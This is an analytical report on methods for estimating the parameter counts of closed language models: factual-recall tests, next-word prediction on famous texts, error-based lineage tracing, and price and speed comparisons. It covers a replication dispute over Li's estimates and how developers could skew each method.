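Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers. In the first version, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost one point. The final score was the average of the seven tier averages.

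Li gave the test to 89 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 14.7 percentage points. Li's explanation is that a few facts appear in training text very often and most appear rarely, and a larger model memorizes further down the list. To estimate a closed model's size, Li solved the fitted line for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

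Here A is the score as a fraction and N is the parameter count in billions. A score of 0.72 gives 10 trillion parameters, while a score of 0.67 gives about 4.6 trillion. Changing 70 answers from refusals to correct, or 35 from wrong to correct, would raise the score by those five points. A small flaw in the test can therefore halve or double the estimate.

Li checked the fit by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.59, and 88% of the estimates were within a factor of three. But the estimate was about 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and about 490 billion for an NVIDIA model that has 70 billion.

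### The dispute over the first estimates

The first version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, or 8.8 trillion with reasoning off, and the larger figure circulated widely on social media. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis with Li's published code and posted their findings on LessWrong.

The paper stated that a tier's score could be negative, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero. If a small model got 10 of the 200 questions in a hard tier right, refused 20 and got 170 wrong, its score for that tier should be −0.80, but the code would record 0. Small models tend to guess, so this *flooring* helped them most. It raised the average score from −0.39 to 0.05 for models below 1 billion parameters, but only from 0.51 to 0.57 for models above 500 billion.

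Flooring made the fitted line flatter, so the same difference in scores implied a larger difference in size. Each extra point of score implied about 17% more parameters with flooring and about 9% more without it.

Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. About a quarter of the questions on computer scientists used a name shared by several established researchers. One Wikidata question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also each have a Cape Simpson. The answer key listed the computer scientist Dan Suciu under programming languages, although his most cited work is on databases, so a model that had memorized more about him could lose a point.

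After they removed the flooring and the flagged questions, their estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices, and did not present the new estimate as the model's true size. They still thought the basic idea was sound.

The corrected version follows the scoring rule as the paper described it, but fits the open models less well. Removing the flooring lowered R², the share of the variation in scores that the line explains, from 0.917 to 0.815. It also widened the 90% interval from a factor of 3.0 in either direction to a factor of 5.7. For Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion parameters, the original method gave 3.1 trillion and the corrected one gave 0.68 trillion.

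In a public reply, Li accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. Li listed the size estimates that resulted from different combinations of three choices: whether to floor the scores, how much to penalize wrong answers, and whether to fit the line to all open models or only to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. For GPT-5.5, the estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li conceded that reporting any single figure would not be honest and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

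Li originally chose the settings that best fit the open models, but settings that fit similarly well can produce very different size estimates. In Li's list, one setting with an R² of 0.91 produced an estimate of 7.6 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, and another with an R² of 0.88 produced an estimate of 3.1 trillion.

### The revised estimates

Li's revised paper no longer penalizes wrong answers. Scores then can't be negative, so flooring makes no difference. Li also removed 89 questions and increased the number of calibration models to 93. The new line is

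A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + 0.242

with an R² of 0.910. In the leave-one-out check, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The table compares the old and new estimates, in trillions of parameters. The last column applies the old penalty, with flooring, to the revised data.

| Model | First version | Revised, no penalty | 90% interval | Revised, old penalty |
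|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15 | 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | 3.5 | 1.1 to 11 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 to 7 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.54 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 1.2 |

The estimate for GPT-5.5 halved, but restoring the old penalty barely changes it, so most of the drop must come from the cleaned questions and the new set of calibration models. The scoring rule matters much more for Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1. Opus 4.7 looked almost twice as large as GPT-4.1 in the first version and a quarter as large in the revised one, so the test can't reliably rank these two models by size.

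Li defends the new rule as the one with the fewest settings to adjust. This makes the estimates harder to manipulate but not necessarily more accurate. The interval reflects how much the open models scatter around the line under one scoring rule, not the uncertainty about which rule to use.

The revised paper and the software's documentation still contain old figures. The paper's abstract gives the first version's fit, and its main table lists GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The documentation, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), shows a sample result of 400 billion parameters for GPT-4.1, less than a fifth of the paper's estimate. It also lists the cost of testing a model as about $0.10 to $3.

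### What held up

The replication confirmed that scores rise strongly with size among open models. Benjamin and Lawrence also agreed that Li's test predicts size better than common benchmarks do. The main reason is that models of the same size keep improving at reasoning tests. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points per month at a fixed size. A size estimate based on that test would therefore be too high for newer models.

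Factual recall showed no such trend. Li added release dates to the fit for 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026. The *Densing Law*, a proposed rule that models' capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, would predict a gain of 1.17 points per month at a fixed size. The measured change was −0.10 points per month (95% interval −0.31 to +0.08). The trend stayed close to zero each time Benjamin and Lawrence repeated this analysis, with and without flooring and with adjustments for differences between developers and model families.

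This result means that open models haven't become noticeably better at storing rare facts per parameter, so a line fitted to older models should still work for newer ones. The result doesn't refute the Densing Law, which was not meant to cover the recall of such facts.

In MoE models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41 in the revised paper. This is consistent with a model storing facts across all its experts. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that part of the gap arises because these models' active parameter counts fall within a narrow range. In the first version's leave-one-out check, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones, a much smaller difference than one would expect from the R² values.

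### Predicting the next word of famous texts

In May 2026, Nikolić tested models' memory with 37 texts that almost every developer's training data should contain, including *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The test shows a model a few consecutive words from a text and asks for the next one. The text itself serves as the answer key, so the test doesn't need a second model for grading.

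The procedure is as follows:

1. From each text, take passages of 4, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 24 words, at 100 random positions per length.
2. Ask for the next word with five different prompts, and count the prediction as correct if any of the five answers is right.
3. Do the same with four obscure texts, which show how well the model guesses words it probably hasn't memorized.
4. Record the accuracy for each famous text and length, both as measured and after subtracting the accuracy on the obscure texts. This gives 444 numbers per model.

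The whole test takes 123,000 prompts per model. Nikolić then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the 444 numbers that varies most between models. If size is the main reason that models differ on this test, the resulting score, z, should track size. On 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

with N again in billions. The R² was 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, all 19 estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. Half the estimate therefore serves as a lower bound.

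Another lower bound comes from comparing models in pairs. For each of 37 texts, the program subtracts one model's average accuracy from the other's. If neither model were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The program flips the signs of the differences in many combinations and checks how often the total is at least as large as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, it concludes that the more accurate model is larger. Among the dense models, about 91% of these conclusions were correct. A closed model's lower bound is the size of the largest dense model it beats, or half its estimated size if that is higher.

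### How tight the bounds are

Nikolić tested the bounds on 16 open-weight MoE models. One bound exceeded the model's total size, although the paper reports that none did. The paper lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22 billion, but the model's eight experts share attention weights, so its true total is 141 billion, less than its bound of 151 billion. With one failure in 16 models, the method's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. The other 15 bounds were between 11% and 60% of the true size. The bound was 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, and 405 billion for DeepSeek V3.1, which has 670 billion.

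The paper argues that the estimate for an MoE model can't exceed the model's total size, because only some of the weights take part in each prediction. WizardLM-2 8x22B is also a counterexample, because its estimate before halving was 302 billion parameters, more than twice its true size.

Nikolić also applied the method to 21 closed models. The table shows some of the results, in billions of parameters.

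| Model | Lower bound | Estimate before halving |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 563 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 405 | 638 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 217 | 435 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 |
| GPT-4o | 111 | 139 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 | 21 |

Within each developer's current lineup, the bounds mostly follow the expected order, although the method had no information about which products should be larger. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion parameters, but this doesn't justify Nikolić's inference that OpenAI has kept its models to a fixed size. All three beat Cohere's Command A, which has 111 billion parameters, but not the next larger dense model. MiMo-V2-Pro has nine times as many parameters as Command A and got the same bound. If the bound is as tight as those observed for MoE models, it is consistent with any size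 from about 100 billion to 1 trillion.

The method also assumes that all developers trained on these texts to a similar extent. To check this, Nikolić ranked the 37 texts by each model's accuracy and found very similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.91 between models. For the four obscure texts, the average correlation was 0.43. But rankings would not reveal whether one developer had trained on all the famous texts twice as often as other developers, which might make its model look larger.

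### Refusals and hidden reasoning

A model that declines to answer can look much smaller than it is. On tier 5 of Li's test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% overall and 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which the revised line would convert to estimates of about 49 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. This 22-fold difference is probably due more to Anthropic's training on when to admit ignorance than to the models' sizes.

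Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. This reasonably accounts for refusals, but other errors can still push an estimate above the true size. Scoring without a penalty for wrong answers also rewards guessing. When GPT-4.1 didn't know a hard fact, it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing 98% to 99% of the time. A guess will rarely be right about a founding year but has a fair chance of being right about which country a mountain is in.

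Refusals matter less in the text test because the prompts tell the model to answer with one word and, in one version, to guess if unsure. Nikolić's bound rises from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, while in Li's first version the newer model's estimated size was less than half the older one's.

A model can look larger when it reasons before answering, even though reasoning adds no weights. Reasoning may help it retrieve a stored fact or rule out implausible answers. In 27 pairs of models with and without reasoning, Li found an average gain of 2.2 points. Using the line fitted in the first version of Li's paper, that gain raises a model's estimated size by about 40%. Benjamin and Lawrence report that the same version estimated Grok-4.20 at 110 billion parameters without reasoning and 540 billion with it.

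Nikolić avoids this problem by testing only models whose reasoning can be turned off. This excluded Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series, and it would also exclude GPT-6 Astra.

### Training data and distillation

A model can only store facts that appear in its training text, and it stores them better when they appear many times. Li found that models know the founding years of journals better than those of towns, even when the journals and towns are equally prominent on Wikipedia. One likely reason is that text about a journal often includes publication dates, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its own page. Filtering the training data differently can therefore change a model's score on factual questions without changing its size.

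The first version estimated 4.1 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5 but only 1.0 trillion for GPT-5.4. Li suggests that the two models are similar in size but differ in their training data. If so, data and training methods alone can change the estimate by a factor of four, which is more than the claimed interval allows.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers, could bias the estimate in either direction. If those answers contain many facts, the small model may use more of its storage capacity than ordinary models of its size and so look larger, though it can't store more than its weights allow. If the answers are mainly reasoning and computer code, it may learn few rare facts and look smaller. Developers also have less reason to train a model on obscure facts if they expect it to look facts up online.

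A developer could also deliberately make a model look smaller by training it to refuse obscure questions or by removing famous texts from its memory, or make it look larger by training it on the published test questions. Li proposes generating new questions from the same databases, which would help against memorized answers but not against refusals. Pine AI's software repository includes a document on how easily an operator could game the estimate, and another on a version designed to resist this.

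### Beyond the largest open model

The largest model in Li's calibration set, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the next largest, from the Kimi K2 series, have about 1 trillion. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is nearly three times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li warns that the true uncertainty for models this large is greater than a factor of 3.2, because few data points determine the upper end of the line. With reasoning off, DeepSeek V4 Pro itself scored so poorly that the method underestimated its size by a factor of about ten.

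The line must eventually bend, because no score can exceed 100%. Li's formula for a single tier is an S-shaped curve that flattens once a model knows nearly all the answers, so the total score should also rise more slowly as more tiers level off. A straight line could then underestimate the size of the highest-scoring models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, could help show whether the line has already started to bend.

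The best evidence that some closed models are larger than any model in the calibration set comes from tier 6. In the first version, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 38.5%. But Li selected these questions because Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer them and Kimi K2.5 could not. If the American companies' training data are more similar to one another than to those of DeepSeek and Moonshot (Kimi's developer), the selection would favor GPT-5.5 regardless of its size. Li excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from the main estimates for a similar reason, but can't remove this possible advantage from other closed models.

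### Tracing a model's origins from shared mistakes

Li also used the answers to test whether two models share weights or training. Shared errors are more revealing than shared correct answers, which are weak evidence because any two good models will get many of the same facts right. If two models both give 1937 as the founding year of a museum that opened in 2006, the mistake may come from a common source.

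For the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6, Li calculated

similarity = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both models got wrong

leaving out refusals. Pairs of models from different companies had a median similarity of 0 and a mean of 0.02. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro had a similarity of 0.56. Li interprets a value of 0.30 or more as a sign of shared weights, 0.10 to 0.30 as further training of a common ancestor, and less than 0.10 as separate training or a substantially changed base.

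| Pair | Similarity | Questions both got wrong | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 0.89 | 9 | Further training |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | 0.23 | Not given | Further training |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 0.13 | 15 | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 0.09 | 33 | Retrained |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 0.00 | 15 | Retrained |

Every step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 also fell below 0.10, so Li considers these models separately trained. But the counts are small. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same wrong answer to 3 of 33 questions, and one more shared wrong answer would have moved them into the range for further training.

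High similarity can also occur without shared weights. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.38 on 21 questions. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored between 0.36 and 0.50 with four models from different companies, which Li thinks may reflect training on text written by other models. Errors in the answer key are another possible cause. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, the test counts this as a shared mistake. Benjamin and Lawrence did not examine the lineage results in detail.

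Models that share a lineage can provide a check on size estimates, because further training normally leaves the parameter count unchanged. The first version gave GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro the same estimate, about 4.1 trillion parameters. It did worse on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which it estimated at 1.4 and 3.2 trillion. Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as a post-training update, so the two probably have the same number of parameters. They also gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions that both missed.

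## How well do the estimates agree with each other and with known sizes?

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 are good models for comparing the methods because several groups have estimated the size of each. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its model's size.

| Model | Method | Date | Estimated parameters | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Price and speed | December 2024 | 200 billion | 100 to 400 billion |
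| GPT-4o | Knowledge questions, first version | April 2026 | 720 billion | 240 billion to 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-4o | Knowledge questions, revised | July 2026 | 390 billion | 120 billion to 1.25 trillion |
| GPT-4o | Next word of famous texts | May 2026 | 139 billion | Lower bound of 111 billion |
| Opus 4.6 | Price regression | April 2026 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |
| Opus 4.6 | Knowledge questions, first version, reasoning off | April 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 0.8 to 7.2 trillion |
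| Opus 4.6 | Same, reasoning on | April 2026 | 5.3 trillion | 1.8 to 16 trillion |
| Opus 4.6 | Knowledge questions, revised, reasoning off | July 2026 | 1.3 trillion | 0.4 to 4 trillion |
| Opus 4.6 | Same, reasoning on | July 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Opus 4.6 | Next word of famous texts | May 2026 | 866 billion | Lower bound of 433 billion |

Epoch AI made the estimate from price and speed, and Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti made the one from price alone. Li wrote the knowledge questions, and Nikolić designed the test on famous texts. Li's revised paper gives no size for GPT-4o, so the figure in the table comes from applying the paper's fitted line to GPT-4o's score of 65.4%.

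### Which disagreements are real

The highest estimate for GPT-4o is about five times the lowest, but much of this gap may come from the methods measuring different things. Nikolić fitted the text test to dense models, and it usually underestimates the total size of a mixture of experts (MoE). On 16 open-weight MoE models, the median estimate was 43% of the true total, and all but one of the estimates were between 20% and 67%. If GPT-4o is a similar MoE, the test's estimate of 139 billion parameters would correspond to a total of roughly 210 to 700 billion, which is compatible with both Epoch AI's estimate and Li's revised one. The same correction gives 1.3 to 4.4 trillion for Opus 4.6, close to Li's revised figures. The correction is rough because Nikolić found no reliable multiplier, and it would not apply if the models are dense.

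The price regression for Opus 4.6 conflicts with Li's revised range. Both estimate total parameters, but the regression's range starts at 14 trillion, well above the top of Li's. The most likely reason is Anthropic's profit margin.

Li suggests combining knowledge scores with price and speed to narrow the range of possible sizes. For GPT-4o, Epoch AI's range, Li's revised interval and Nikolić's lower bound all allow a size between about 120 and 400 billion parameters. This range is narrower than Li's interval, but its upper limit depends entirely on Epoch AI's judgment that its estimate could be off by a factor of two.

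The two memory tests give conflicting sizes for several other closed models. The table lists these sizes in billions of parameters, again using Li's line where the paper gives only a score.

| Model | Famous texts (lower bound) | Revised knowledge questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 572 (405) | 49 (15 to 157) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 563 (405) | 766 (240 to 2,500) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 (9) | 245 (77 to 790) |
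| GPT-4.1 mini | 21 (12) | 500 (156 to 1,600) |
| GPT-4.1 | 122 (111) | 2,200 (677 to 6,900) |

Sonnet 4 refused most of Li's harder questions, which explains why it looks so small on that test. GPT-4.1 almost always guessed, but this explains only a small part of its 18-fold gap, because the estimate falls only to 1.2 trillion when Li penalizes wrong answers. The rest of the gap may exist because OpenAI's models saw more of the kinds of facts that Li asks about, or because later training weakened their word-for-word recall of books, but neither test can distinguish between these explanations.

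### Agreement on a wrong answer

Open-weight models show whether agreement between the two memory tests is reassuring. Sizes are again in billions of parameters.

| Model | True total | Famous texts | Revised knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 37 | 35 |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 300 | 89 | 73 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 | 198 | 296 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 | 156 | 356 |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 444 | 1,300 |

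The two tests give almost the same estimate for Llama 4 Scout, but both estimates are about a third of its true size. Anything that weakens a model's recall, such as its training data or later fine-tuning, can lower both scores. The tests' agreement on Opus 4.6 is therefore weaker evidence of its size than if their errors were independent.

Li's revised line placed 72% of the open models within a factor of two of their true size and 86% within a factor of three. Some errors are large enough to reverse the order of two models. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but with reasoning off, the line gives 1.5 trillion for Flash and 181 billion for Pro.

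### Closed models whose sizes became public

The best test of an estimate is a closed model whose developer later publishes the weights. xAI launched Grok-2 as a closed model in August 2024 and released the weights a year later. xAI's catalog page, *Grok 2*, lists 269.5 billion parameters, and *LLM Architecture Evolution* (jianyuh, 2025) reports that about 115 billion of them are active.

Before the release, the consultant Alan Thompson estimated on the web page *Grok* that Grok-2 had about 600 billion parameters, 2.2 times the actual number. Neither Li nor Nikolić tested Grok-2. One estimate is too few to judge how accurate such guesses usually are.

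Grok-2's price allows a check of the method after the fact. AI Stats' *Grok-2* lists $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The output price matches GPT-4o's in Epoch AI's comparison, so an outsider who assumed the two models were the same size would have estimated 200 billion parameters, which is 26% too low. This test is generous because it omits speed, which Epoch AI also used but AI Stats does not list for Grok-2.

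Size estimates based on input price depend heavily on the assumed margin. With the costs assumed in the earlier example of a $2 input price, a 90% margin implies about the right number of active parameters, while a 50% margin implies five times as many.

Knowing Grok-2's exact width and depth would not have been enough to determine its size. The model has 64 layers and a width of 8,192. With the default proportions that Ellis and colleagues use, those dimensions give 58 billion parameters, which is half of the model's active parameters and about a fifth of its total.

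xAI had also released an earlier model, Grok-1. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, quotes the company's description of it as having 314 billion parameters, with 25% active. Grok-2 therefore has 14% fewer total parameters than its predecessor but almost 50% more active ones. Its download is also larger, at about 500 gigabytes according to xAI, compared with 318 for Grok-1, apparently because xAI stored the weights at 16 bits instead of 8. Which model is "bigger" depends on what one counts.

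The only official evidence of the sizes of Grok 3 and Grok 4 is a remark by Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that he told investors Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of either model.

| Model | Disclosed size | Estimate | Made before disclosure? | Estimate divided by disclosed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 269.5 billion (weights) | 600 billion (Thompson) | Yes | 2.2 |
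| Grok-2 | 269.5 billion (weights) | 200 billion (same price as GPT-4o) | No | 0.74 |
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion (Musk's remark) | 2.1 trillion (revised knowledge questions) | No | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion (Musk's remark) | 2.0 trillion (revised knowledge questions) | No | 0.67 |

Musk's figure is well within Li's intervals for both models, but this is a weak test because those intervals extend from about 0.6 trillion to more than 6 trillion parameters. A release of the Grok 3 weights would allow a better test. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that Musk promised to release them within about six months, but Li's revised paper, from July 2026, still treats Grok 3 as closed.

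Unofficial leaks are much weaker evidence. *Grok 4.20 at 0.5T Params, 1.5T Model in 5 Weeks* (gentic.news, 2026), an AI-written page, repeats an unverified social media post that put Grok 4.20 at 0.5 trillion parameters. Li's line gives 689 billion with reasoning off and about 460 billion with it on. The figures are close, but the post's number could itself be an estimate.

The same caution applies to the figure Epoch AI used as a starting point, the 1.8 trillion parameters often attributed to GPT-4. Li's line gives about 620 billion for GPT-4, with an interval of 190 billion to 2 trillion, which includes 1.8 trillion but is too wide to confirm it.

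OpenAI confirmed all five widths that Carlini and colleagues extracted, but no size estimate has passed as strict a check.

### Different designs, same observations

A speed or a price is a single number that depends on many choices an outsider can't see, so very different models can have the same speed or price.

Suppose one company serves a dense model with 70 billion parameters, and another serves the MoE model DeepSeek-V3. Both store the weights at 8 bits and rent H100 chips for $3 per hour. For simplicity, assume that reading the weights takes all the time and that each pass produces one token per customer.

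| | Dense model | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 37 billion |
| Chips | 8 | 77 |
| Customers served at once | 100 | 960 |
| Weights read per pass | 70 GB | 671 GB |
| Time per pass | 2.6 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds |
| Cost per million output tokens | $0.17 | $0.17 |

DeepSeek-V3 needs almost ten times as many chips, but almost ten times as many customers share the cost. If both companies have the same margin, the two models have the same speed and price despite differing almost tenfold in total size. In practice, communication between the chips and reading customers' KV caches would also take time, but the companies could offset any resulting differences in speed or price by changing the number of chips, the batch size or the margin.

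A memory test can distinguish models like these. On Li's questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.8% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 52.2%. But memory tests can fail to distinguish other pairs. Hermes 4, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, also scored 52.2%, so Li's line gives the same estimate, 58 billion parameters, for Hermes 4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Combining methods rules out some designs but usually leaves more than one possible.

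### One name, several models

Comparisons between methods assume that the estimates are for the same model. Epoch AI used the price and speed of the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Li and Nikolić list only "gpt-4o". The check on Grok-2 has the same problem, because Musk called the released model Grok 2.5, while xAI's page calls it Grok 2. The released weights may not be exactly those that customers used in August 2024.

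A provider can also use one model name for a *router*, a program that sends each request to one of several models. Suppose a router sends half of Li's questions, at random, to a model with 100 billion parameters and half to one with 1 trillion. By Li's line, the models would score 56% and 72%, averaging 64%, which corresponds to about 316 billion parameters, the size of neither model. A real router would probably choose by difficulty or length, so a speed test and a knowledge test could reach different models.

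Repeating a test after an update may also fail to show whether the model's size changed. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters and GLM-4.6 has 357 billion, but with reasoning on, Li's estimate rose from 479 billion to 1 trillion. Someone who didn't know the true sizes might conclude that the developer had doubled the model's size.

Similar doubts apply to the open-weight models used for calibration. Li reports that Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin found that 11 of 31 API endpoints for Llama models gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights. Li and Nikolić both tested models through OpenRouter, so some of their calibration scores may come from altered versions.

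### How a developer could mislead each method

A developer can make a model look larger by slowing it down. Under Erdil's rule that speed falls with the square root of size, halving the speed makes a dense model look four times as large. Outsiders can reduce the effect of random delays by repeating the test, but they can't average away a fixed schedule, such as sending every model's answers at 50 tokens per second. To fake extra depth in the test by Ellis and colleagues, a developer would have to make the delay before the first token grow with the square of the prompt's length. Making a model look smaller is more expensive, because the developer has to pay for faster service.

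Prices are easier to manipulate. On Premoli and colleagues' 2026 curve, halving a model's price reduces its estimated size to about a quarter. Selling two models at the same price hides which one is larger. Manipulating prices in these ways loses the developer revenue or customers.

Training can distort size estimates based on memory tests. If a developer removed famous books from a model's memory, perhaps because of copyright concerns, Nikolić's lower bound would still be true but less informative. Extra training on the same books is a bigger problem, because it could raise the bound above the model's real size.

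A developer could also make a model look larger by letting it look up facts without telling the customer. Li thinks this is not happening on factual questions, because no model answered more than about 28% of the hardest ones correctly.

Distorting every estimate at once would be much harder. To pass off a model with a trillion parameters as one with 200 billion, a developer would have to serve it unusually fast, charge little for it and suppress knowledge that customers might want. If the API exposed enough logprobs to measure the width, padding the final layer would not help, because padding can only make a model look wider.

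Ordinary training to admit ignorance can also produce a gap between two methods' estimates, as it probably did for Claude Sonnet 4, so such a gap is not necessarily evidence of deception.
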